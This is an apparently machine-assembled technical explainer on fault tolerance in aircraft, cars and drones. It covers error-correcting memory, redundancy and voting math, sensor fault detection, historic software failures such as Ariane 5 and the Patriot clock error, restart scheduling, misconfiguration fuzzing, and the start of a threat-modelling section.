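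Radiation's involvement is also uncertain. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except a radiation upset. That conclusion depends on Airbus having tested every plausible cause, and the company has published few details.

The authorities have been more cautious. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued in July to replace its emergency order, calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It still bars L104 from the affected aircraft but allows other approved versions in addition to L103+. The NTSB has had the ELACs examined in France by their manufacturer, Thales. Its published account lists the software design as a possible contributing factor, but says the investigation is ongoing and gives no probable cause.

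A software update cannot change how often particles hit a chip, but it can change what happens afterwards. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), an experienced avionics engineer, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not protect the function's data well enough. He presents this as a guess. If he is right, the particle was an external fault and L104 contained the vulnerability that let it do harm. Under ISO 26262, the flipped bit would be a random hardware fault and the inadequate protection a systematic fault, and the recall could remove only the systematic fault.

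### Protecting memory and processors

Daniels explains that airliners do not use radiation-resistant chips because such chips are bigger, heavier and slower, and need more power. Instead, airliners typically use error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits alongside the data.

A small example, the Hamming code, uses seven bits numbered 1 to 7. Bits 1, 2 and 4 are check bits, and the other four hold data. Each check bit belongs to a group:

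| Check bit | Bits in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

When the memory stores data, it sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of ones. If bit 6 later flips, the groups of check bits 2 and 4 become odd, while the group of check bit 1 stays even. The numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of the wrong bit, 2 + 4 = 6, and the memory flips that bit back. Computer memory commonly uses eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two.

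Error-correcting memory does not protect data while the processor is working on it, for instance in registers, but programmers can add their own protection. When Daniels worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the software restored it from another. An inverted copy also helps detect a disturbance that sets the same bits to zero in every copy, because the copies then no longer match.

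Lockstep processors detect errors in calculations. Two cores run the same instructions on the same data, and a circuit compares their outputs. The cores often run a few clock cycles apart so that one electrical disturbance does not corrupt both in the same way. The comparison catches silent data corruption when only one core is defective, but a mismatch does not show which core is wrong. The system usually restarts the processor or hands control to another one. A car may be able to brake safely in the meantime, but a drone that has to keep flying needs another working computer.

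### Voting and shared causes

With three units doing the same job, a machine can keep working after one fails. A voter compares their outputs and passes on the value that at least two agree on. For measurements, which rarely match exactly, the voter can take the middle value. If three height sensors read 65.9, 66.1 and 0 metres, the result is 65.9.

Let r be the probability that one unit works throughout a mission. Assume that the units fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system works in two cases:

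- All three units work, with probability r³.
- Exactly two work, with probability 3r²(1 − r), because any one of the three may be the failed one.

The sum is the reliability of the whole system:

R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

If each unit fails with probability 0.01, then r = 0.99 and R = 0.999702. The system fails with probability of about 0.0003, roughly 1/34 that of a single unit.

The advantage shrinks as the units age. When r falls below one half, three units with a voter are less reliable than one unit alone, because at least two of the three are then more likely than not to have failed. If units fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, the average time to failure of the triple system is five-sixths of a single unit's. Triple redundancy therefore suits short missions with repairs in between, such as flights, better than years of unattended operation.

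Now suppose a tenth of each unit's failures have a cause that disables all three at once. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.001, and each unit fails on its own with a probability of 0.009. The probability that at least two units fail independently, which makes the vote fail, is 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³, or about 0.00024. Adding the probability of a shared failure brings the system's failure probability to about 0.0012, four times as high as before.

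| Arrangement | Probability of system failure |
|---|---|
| One unit | 0.01 |
| Three units, all failures independent | 0.0003 |
| Three units, a tenth of failures shared | 0.0012 |
| Five units, a tenth of failures shared | 0.0010 |

The shared cause now accounts for about four-fifths of the risk. Adding two more units would hardly help, because the risk cannot fall below 0.001 no matter how many the designer adds. Halving the share of failures that come from common causes would reduce the risk more than adding units would.

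Redundant units can fail together because of a shared power supply, overheating, water, a bad production batch or identical software in every channel. In the Orca accident, one wrong stored value stopped the motors and disabled the parachute. Designers reduce such risks by separating the units physically and giving them different power sources. They can also use dissimilar hardware and software from different manufacturers, a practice that Astronomy describes in airliners. A second lidar of the same type protects against a broken lidar, but rain that distorts the readings of the first will probably distort those of the second.

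Voting also assumes that every voter receives the same data. A sensor with a weak electrical signal may send a value that one computer reads as 0 and another as 1. This is a Byzantine fault, in which a component sends different values to different parts of the system. Three computers that exchange readings without digital signatures cannot always agree on the correct value if one of them has this kind of fault, so the system needs at least four.

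The software that combines redundant readings can undo their benefit. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. One of its three air data units was sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. After a spike, the flight control software held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the current reading again. A second spike arrived at that moment, and the computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall.

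SIDC writes that the Australian investigators considered it extremely unlikely that a radiation upset caused the spikes, while Astronomy writes that they thought it possible. Whatever the cause, two healthy units were not enough, because the software let the faulty unit's spikes through. Airbus later redesigned that part of the software.

### Detecting and isolating sensor faults

A small drone may not have room for three of every component, so its software also relies on residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted readings. Noise alone produces small residuals, so the designer has to decide how large one must be before the software treats the sensor as unreliable.

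Suppose the drone's height readings have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, or 0.3 metres. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a healthy sensor exceeds the threshold in 0.27% of readings. At ten readings a second, that means about 97 false alarms an hour.

The drone could instead wait for three such readings in a row. If the noise in successive readings is independent, this reduces false alarms to about one every 1,400 hours. Real noise often comes in bursts, for example in rain or gusts, so the true rate would be higher. Waiting also delays detection by 0.2 seconds, during which a drone descending at 2 metres per second drops another 40 centimetres. A larger threshold reduces false alarms without this delay, but it misses smaller faults.

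A chi-squared test combines several residuals into one number. For two independent residuals r₁ and r₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is:

z = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)²

If the residuals for height and vertical speed are both 2.5 standard deviations from zero, neither exceeds a threshold of three, so separate tests raise no alarm. A combined test adds their squares, giving z = 6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5, and raises an alarm because z exceeds its threshold of 11.8. With healthy sensors and normally distributed noise, this happens in only 0.27% of cases, about half the false alarm rate of the two separate tests together. When the residuals are correlated, engineers use the general form z = rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and S is the table of their expected variances and covariances.

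Slow drift can escape all these tests because the estimator follows it. In the earlier example of the descending drone, the estimator corrected its prediction by 0.3 times the residual. If the lidar drifts by 1 centimetre per second, or 1 millimetre per reading, the residual settles at 1/0.3, or about 3.3 millimetres, which is far too small to notice in noise of 10 centimetres. After ten minutes, the estimated height is wrong by 6 metres, and none of the tests has detected the drift.

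A system can detect slow lidar drift by comparing the lidar with a sensor that does not drift with it, such as a barometer or satellite positioning. Software can add up the differences over time, so that a small but persistent error eventually crosses a threshold while random noise mostly cancels out. This takes longer than testing single readings, but a slow drift leaves more time to react.

Once an alarm has signalled a fault, comparing three sources of height can show which sensor caused it. If the barometer and satellite receiver agree with each other but not with the lidar, the lidar is probably faulty. Engineers can also run several estimators that each ignore a different sensor. Only the estimator that ignores the faulty sensor will have residuals that look normal. With only two sources, the drone can detect a disagreement but needs other information to tell which source is wrong.

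### Adapting to a weakened actuator

A worn motor also produces residuals, because the machine no longer responds to commands as the model predicts. But the sensors still agree with each other, which helps the software distinguish a bad motor from a bad sensor.

In the simple control loop from the previous section, each step multiplied the deviation by A − BK = 1.2 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.3. Wear lowers B, the effect of a command. If B halves, the multiplier rises to 0.75, and the machine recovers more slowly but stays stable. If B falls to 0.2, the multiplier is 1.02, and deviations grow.

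An adaptive controller estimates the new B and raises K, the strength of the correction, to compensate. At B = 0.2, a K of 4.5 restores the multiplier to 0.3 if the motor can deliver the larger commands. However, adaptation can hide wear until the motor reaches its limit, so maintenance staff need to see the estimate of B. If the controller mistakes a sensor fault for wear, the larger K also amplifies the sensor's errors.

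If the actuator fails completely, B is zero and no value of K helps. The controller must then redistribute the work among the remaining actuators, and it may have to give up part of the task. Mueller and D'Andrea showed in 2014 that a drone with four propellers can stay in the air after losing one if it stops trying to hold its heading. It spins continuously but can still control its height and position well enough to land.

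### Hardware targets for cars

ISO 26262 turns the reliability of a car's electronics into numerical targets. It grades hazards from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Hardware for the highest level, D, has three targets:

- Random hardware failures should violate a given safety goal, such as "the car must not brake without reason", less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour.
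- At least 99% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware should be free of faults that can violate the goal directly without a safety mechanism catching them.
- At least 90% of the remaining failure rate should be free of latent faults, which stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous.

If the hardware behind an automatic brake has a total failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the 99% target allows 1% of that, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, to lead directly to a violation. This already equals the entire limit in the first target. Of the remaining 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, at most 10% may be latent.

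A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one failure in 100 million hours. A fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day could still have three or four such failures a year for each safety goal. The silent data corruption that Meta noticed occurred at a rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per processor-hour, almost 30 times the target. Only some wrong results would endanger a car, but the comparison shows why a driving computer cannot rely on an unchecked graphics processor.

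The targets cover only random faults. A flaw like the one suspected in L104 has no meaningful failure rate per hour, and ISO 26262 addresses such flaws by setting requirements for how engineers develop and test the product. Faults that the driver notices also count toward meeting the target for latent faults. A driverless car has no driver to see a warning light, so its own diagnostics have to find these faults.

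### Fault-injection experiments

Hardware rarely fails during a test, so engineers inject faults. They flip bits in memory, corrupt variables or disconnect sensors, usually in a simulator, and check whether the vehicle becomes dangerous.

The effect of a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. If a neural network stores the number 0.5 in the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the value to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm every later calculation that uses it. Limiting values to a plausible range can stop many errors of this size with little extra computation.

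Even a large error may do no harm if it lasts for only one camera image, because the next image replaces the wrong value before the car has moved far. Random fault injection therefore mostly produces harmless faults. *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem using driving software from Nvidia and Baidu.

They measured safety as the distance the car could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needed to stop. A fault was dangerous if it reduced this difference to zero or below. They then trained a Bayesian network, a model of how the software's variables influence one another, on simulated drives. The model let them estimate the effect of a particular variable taking a wrong value at a particular moment, and select the most dangerous combinations without simulating every one.

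The method found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. Finding no dangerous faults through random injection is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle is safe, because such faults may be confined to a few moments, such as when the car ahead starts to brake. The method searched for the worst cases, so its count of 561 can't be used as a failure rate. To estimate the risk on the road, an engineer would still need to know how often hardware corrupts those variables at those moments.

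## Software bugs, ageing, misconfiguration and overload

A software bug is a systematic fault, so it causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions recur, however new the hardware is. A spare computer protects against a burnt-out chip, since two chips seldom burn out together, but if it runs the same program, the input that makes the first computer fail will make the spare fail too.

### Identical copies and Ariane 5

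On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It had two units with identical hardware and software for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and the other running in parallel as a backup.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single conversion from a 64-bit number to a signed 16-bit integer. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and exceeded 32,767, the largest value such an integer can hold. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their limits.

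The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly than Ariane 5. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds because this feature had made it easier to resume an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown, and the developers chose not to change software that worked.

Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error but protected only four, because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and believed the other three would stay within safe limits. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

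The rocket was lost because of both the oversized number and a specification that required a unit to shut down its processor after any error the software detected. Shutting down is reasonable after a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over, but here it switched off two healthy units. The Board thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead. It blamed a culture of planning only for random hardware failures, and recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

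### Independently written versions

Different programs might not fail together the way identical ones do. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed in the late 1970s, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the results. The reliability calculations for hardware voting apply to software only if the versions fail independently.

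Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that they would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

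Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. To work out how often programs would fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇:

P(none fails) = P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

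About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all affected programs from both universities.

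Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about 17 times lower. If the failures had been independent, the same 27 single-program failure rates would have given about 0.000001 for groups of three, more than 600 times lower than the single-program average.

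Most of the critics they answer, Avižienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, supported N-version programming. Avižienis blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and he and his colleagues conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams each wrote a flight control program in a different language. They found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, and one more pair afterwards.

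Knight and Leveson reply that voting depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, not on whether their faults look alike. Some of their own programs failed together because of faults in unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA papers reported no failure rates, so nobody could test whether those programs failed independently. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, tested for this and also rejected independence.

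This answers the claim that the UCLA results contradict Knight and Leveson's, but not the claim that a stricter process would reduce shared failures. To settle that, someone would have to program the same problem under both processes. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small application and did not claim that N-version programming is useless.

Joseph also objected that the voter gives a wrong answer only if most versions make the same error. If they fail in different ways, the voter can at least detect that they disagree. How much this helps depends on what the machine can do next. A warehouse robot can stop when two programs disagree, but a drone in the air still needs a usable command. The Airbus A310's flap controls used two different programs and disconnected when the results differed too much, because the crew had other procedures for landing safely.

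In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 programs in three languages, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the same inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Changing the AI model or the programming language did not eliminate these shared failures.

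Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this bug reports that the points do not fit, although they do.

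Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method, but the benefit was uneven. One very bad program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and voting handles such a program well. Nearly a third of the groups of three still failed, almost all of them about 419 times, because at least two members shared the geometry mistake. Having different teams write the programs therefore protects well against one team's blunder but does little against a mistake that comes naturally to most authors.

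### Software ageing

Some faults do harm only after a program has run for a long time. *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift* (2025) defines software ageing as declining performance or new failures during long continuous operation, as internal errors accumulate and use up the computer's resources. The running program's state changes while its code stays the same.

In a memory leak, a program keeps reserving memory and never releases it. If a robot's mapping program leaks 30 megabytes an hour and the computer has 600 megabytes free, the memory runs out after 20 hours. In fragmentation, enough memory is free in total, but it is scattered in pieces, so a program that needs one large block for a camera image cannot get it.

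*Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) describes 50-hour runs of applications written by AI. Memory use grew steadily in all of them, by about 1.5 gigabytes in a credit card application. The response time of an image converter rose by about 0.77 seconds every hour. The study didn't test robots, and growth alone doesn't prove ageing, but a robot that works long shifts would be exposed to the same kind of fault.

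Counter overflow is a more abrupt form of ageing. In 2015, the FAA ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power of every Boeing 787 at regular intervals because a software counter in the generator control units could overflow after 248 days of continuous power. Because the counters had started together, all the units would enter failsafe mode simultaneously and cut off all alternating current, despite the redundant generators. The period matches a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 2³¹ hundredths, or 248.6 days.

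### The Patriot clock error

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, attributes the failure to an error in the battery's calculation of time that grew as it ran.

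The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100… without end, just as one third is 0.333… in decimal. The computer cut the number off to fit a 24-bit register, which made it too small by about 0.000000095, as the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* explains. The rest is multiplication:

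- 100 hours are 360,000 seconds, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 gives a time error of about 0.343 seconds.
- At 2,000 metres per second, a missile travels about 687 metres in that time.

GAO's table of errors implies a speed of 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the distance about 575 metres. Either distance was far too large, because after first detecting a missile, the radar predicted where it would appear next and processed echoes only from a window around that point.

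| Hours of running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target lay outside the window.

The prediction needed only the time between two radar pulses, however, so an equal error in both times should have almost cancelled. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that the errors did not cancel because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help the Patriot handle fast missiles, but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The software then subtracted a time with the old error from a time without it, so the whole error remained.

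Two weeks earlier, Israeli data had shown the problem in a system that had been running for eight hours. The US Army assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long. On 21 February it warned them about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, but it is less certain that this would have saved the soldiers. Skeel notes that there were serious doubts about the Patriot's ability to hit Scuds at all.

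### Choosing when to restart

Rejuvenation is a planned restart that clears accumulated errors. When the error grows at a known rate, the longest safe interval between restarts is the tolerable error divided by that rate. The Patriot's window shifted by 20% in eight hours, or 2.5% an hour, and tracking failed at a 50% shift, so the limit was 20 hours. Restarting every few hours, as GAO suggested, leaves a sensible margin.

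Leaks and fragmentation depend on what the machine does, so the time of failure is uncertain. Restarting too often wastes time, and restarting too seldom risks a failure. Suppose a planned restart costs c hours of work, an unplanned failure costs C hours, and the chance of failure per hour rises with running time t as a × t. The chance of failing before a restart at time T is then about aT²/2, as long as it is small. The average loss per hour is:

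L(T) = (c + C × aT²/2) / T

The loss is smallest at T = √(2c/(aC)).

Suppose a warehouse robot loses 90 seconds (0.025 hours) to each restart and 10 hours to each failure, and a is 0.0002. The best interval between restarts is √(0.05/0.002) = 5 hours, which loses 1% of working time. Restarting every hour would lose 2.6%, and every 20 hours about 2.1%. If failures came at a constant rate, restarts would not help, because a freshly started program would be as likely to fail as an old one.

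A machine can also monitor its free memory and response times and restart when they reach a threshold. Changes in workload complicate this, because a robot that starts mapping a larger building needs more memory even without a memory leak. *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift* therefore tests detectors that adapt when the pattern of use changes.

The machine must also be in a state where it can restart safely. A delivery drone can restart on the ground between flights, but Ariane 5 could not have restarted its units in the air, because recalculating the rocket's orientation was too difficult. Restarting redundant computers at different times avoids losing them all at once and keeps their counters from overflowing together. *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023) proposes using timed restarts to remove an intruder's changes to a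 drone's software.

Restarting a system clears the effects of a bug but does not fix it. In 2017, the European regulator, EASA, ordered regular restarts of the Airbus A350 because some systems could lose communication after 149 hours of continuous power (*Integrated Modular Avionics*, 2017). By 2019, the revised order exempted aircraft built with two modifications. For the 787, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* replaced the restarts with new software in 2018.

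### Wrong settings

The two main open-source autopilots for drones, ArduPilot and PX4, let users adjust hundreds of parameters, such as how strongly the drone corrects its tilt. A drone running correct code can still crash because someone entered a bad value. Range checks catch obvious mistakes but can miss unsafe combinations of values.

For example, in the simple control loop, each step multiplies the drone's deviation from its desired state by A − BK, with A = 1.2. Suppose users can set the correction strength K from 0.5 to 2 and a motor scaling factor, which acts as B, from 0.5 to 1.5. Both default to 1.

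| K | B | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Deviation shrinks quickly |
| 2 | 1 | −0.8 | Deviation changes sides but shrinks |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.3 | Deviation changes sides but shrinks |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.8 | Deviation changes sides and grows |

Each maximum value is safe when the other setting is at its default. Together, they turn a deviation of 10 centimetres into one of 18 centimetres on the opposite side, then 32 on the first side, and the swings keep growing until the drone falls.

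Researchers look for such settings by fuzzing, running a program with many automatically varied inputs and watching for bad behaviour. *RVFuzzer* (Kim et al., 2019) varied the parameters of ArduPilot and PX4 in a simulator, using signs of instability to choose the next values. It found 89 cases in which the software failed to check a parameter properly, 87 of them previously unknown. *PGFuzz* (2021), by another team, varied commands and surroundings as well as parameters, and checked whether the drone broke its documented rules. It found 156 previously unknown bugs in three autopilots.

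Combinations are harder to search, since ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, trained a model to predict which combinations would make a drone unstable, so they did not have to simulate every candidate. More than 85% of the combinations they reported led to instability. These counts do not measure how often users choose such settings, and a simulator can miss problems that depend on real wind or worn motors.

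A safe setting can also become unsafe when the machine changes, as with the heavier payload described earlier. Bulusu adds that a seemingly harmless change to the software's sensor sampling rate can make a stable machine unstable. He believes that such mismatches cause a large share of real failures, but gives no count.

Software can catch some misconfigurations before a flight by checking settings in combination and comparing them with an approved list. A short hover also helps, because the power a drone needs to hover indicates its weight. If the weight doesn't match the configured payload, the drone can land before it picks up speed.

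### Overload and missed deadlines

A correct command can still do harm if it arrives late. In the same control loop, with A = 1.2, B = 1 and K = 0.9, a punctual controller leaves 30% of the deviation after each step. If every command arrives one step late, the loop becomes:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.9x(k−1)

The deviation now swings back and forth, and the swings shrink by only about 5% per step. With commands two steps late, the swings grow by about 14% per step. The drone loses control even though no program has crashed or produced a wrong number. Bagchi and colleagues call this a soft failure, and it can end in a physical crash.

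Lateness often comes from resource contention, in which programs compete for a processor, memory or network. Suppose a drone runs three tasks on one processor:

| Task | Runs every | Longest running time | Share of processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt control | 10 ms | 2 ms | 20% |
| Position estimate | 20 ms | 5 ms | 25% |
| Obstacle detection | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20% |

In 1973, Chung Laung Liu and James Layland proved that n independent tasks in such systems will meet all their deadlines if the task with the shortest period always has priority and the tasks' total share of processor time does not exceed n(2^(1/n) − 1). For three tasks the limit is 78%, and these need only 65%.

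The guarantee fails if the longest running times are underestimated. If obstacle detection needs 60 milliseconds among dense trees, the total rises to 105% of the available processor time, and no scheduler can meet every deadline. With fixed priorities, tilt control stays on time and only obstacle detection falls behind. If the tasks took equal turns instead, the drone might fail to detect trees in time and also lose its balance.

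Isolation limits the damage further. Designers can reserve a processor core for flight control and give other programs fixed budgets of time and memory. A separate core is not enough if the cores share a memory connection, because an image-processing program that saturates the connection slows every core.

Tasks can also block one another through shared data. On NASA's Mars Pathfinder in 1997, a low-priority weather task locked a resource that an urgent task needed, and then medium-priority tasks kept the weather task from finishing. The urgent task missed its deadline, and a watchdog timer repeatedly restarted the computer. Engineers on Earth fixed the problem by switching on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives the task holding a lock the priority of the task waiting for it.

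When demand still exceeds capacity, the machine can shed load by postponing logging, shrinking images or skipping some of them, but it then has to adjust its behaviour. At 10 metres per second, a drone that checks for obstacles every 200 milliseconds instead of every 100 flies an extra metre between checks, so it should slow down. Leaving spare capacity avoids these choices but has its own drawbacks, as Ariane 5's workload limit of 80% illustrates.

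### Bugs found in driving and drone software

Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, by 13 root causes and 20 symptoms. The most common causes were incorrectly implemented algorithms and wrong configurations. Wang and colleagues (2021) examined 569 bugs in the drone systems PX4 and ArduPilot and identified eight types specific to drones, including wrong limits, bad parameters and faulty initialisation.

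Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) returned to Apollo and Autoware in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examining 1,331 bug fixes. Many of the fixes concerned path planning, data flow between modules, or configuration, and some kinds of bug recurred. Configuration is thus a recurring problem in both cars and drones, although it gets less attention than coding errors. These studies cover only open-source projects and bugs that were noticed and fixed, so they provide little evidence about rare failures in commercial fleets.

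The faults call for different defences:

| Fault | Suitable defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bug with foreseeable conditions | Testing, repeated after every change | Misses rare combinations of conditions |
| Arithmetic overflow or broken logical rule | Formal verification | Depends on correct assumptions |
| Mistake peculiar to one team | Independently written versions | Teams share some mistakes |
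| Leak or growing clock error | Planned restart until a fix is ready | Not always possible during operation |
| Unsafe setting | Fuzzing and checks before operation | Simulators differ from real machines |
| Overload | Scheduling analysis, isolation, load shedding | Running times may exceed estimates |
| Bug introduced by an update | Staged release and a way to go back | A small trial misses rare failures |

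Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. It could have shown whether Ariane 5's number would always fit into 16 bits, but a proof that assumed Ariane 4's trajectory would have been falsely reassuring.

Testing cannot establish very low failure rates. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in 100 million hours, engineers would need about 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years on a thousand machines running continuously. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that redundancy does not solve this problem, because experiments also cannot confirm that redundant versions fail independently at such low rates.

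Regression testing, which repeats old tests after each change, is more achievable and would probably have caught the flaw in the Orca's filter. Robot tests can be slow because they often need a simulator. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang et al., 2025) reviews 122 studies on making regression testing more efficient.

Over-the-air updates let a company fix bugs quickly, and Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, regard them as essential for large self-driving fleets. But an update can also spread a new bug to every vehicle overnight. Suppose an update causes one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that means ten failures a day. If the company first sends the update to 100 cars, it can expect only one failure in ten days,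 so a week's trial has only about an even chance of revealing the bug. A longer trial would be more likely to reveal it, but if the update also fixes a dangerous fault, the rest of the fleet keeps driving with that fault until the trial ends.

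## Attacks through sensors, networks and control software

Suppose a drone has two height sensors that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. That figure doesn't apply if an attacker can disable both sensors with one device, because they then fail whenever the attacker chooses, and nobody can predict that time from their service records.

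Attackers can also look for the moment when a fault does the most harm, much as Jha and colleagues did in their fault-injection experiments. Designers therefore have to consider the worst outcome an attacker with given means could cause, not the average outcome.

Even where interference is common enough to count, its rate varies with time and place. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airline trade association IATA, uses data that aircraft record automatically. These aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021 and a provisional 57.1 times in 2025. The count covers losses from any cause, but many of the hotspots lie near conflict zones, and IATA considers armed forces the main source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. A rate measured on quiet routes in 2021 would have been a poor estimate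 of the risk to a flight past Kaliningrad in 2025.

### Threat models

Attacks have no usable failure rate, so engineers start from a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Published threat models differ widely. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who wants to push a vehicle off its path and can place one laser device beside the road. This attacker knows the route and the lidar's specifications but cannot see the vehicle's software or sensor data. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows the machine's model, estimator, alarm settings and readings, and can change every reading. In *When Stealth Requires Memory* (2026), the attacker interferes with the link between a sensor and a remote estimator without knowing the model or which detector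 is in use.

A defence that works against an attacker who knows everything about the system also works against attackers who know less but have the same access, though such a defence may cost too much or not exist. If a defence has been tested only against an attacker who knows little about the system, it may fail once somebody leaks the design documents.

For road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434 turns threat modelling into a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. For forged braking commands, it might go like this:

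1. The analysts list what needs protection, here the integrity of braking commands, and the damage if protection fails, such as sudden braking on a motorway.
2. They describe the threat: somebody sends false commands.
3. They rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe.
4. They trace the paths an attacker could take, for instance from the mobile connection through the entertainment unit to the internal network.
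5. They rate how feasible each path is, from very low to high. One method considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attacker would need.
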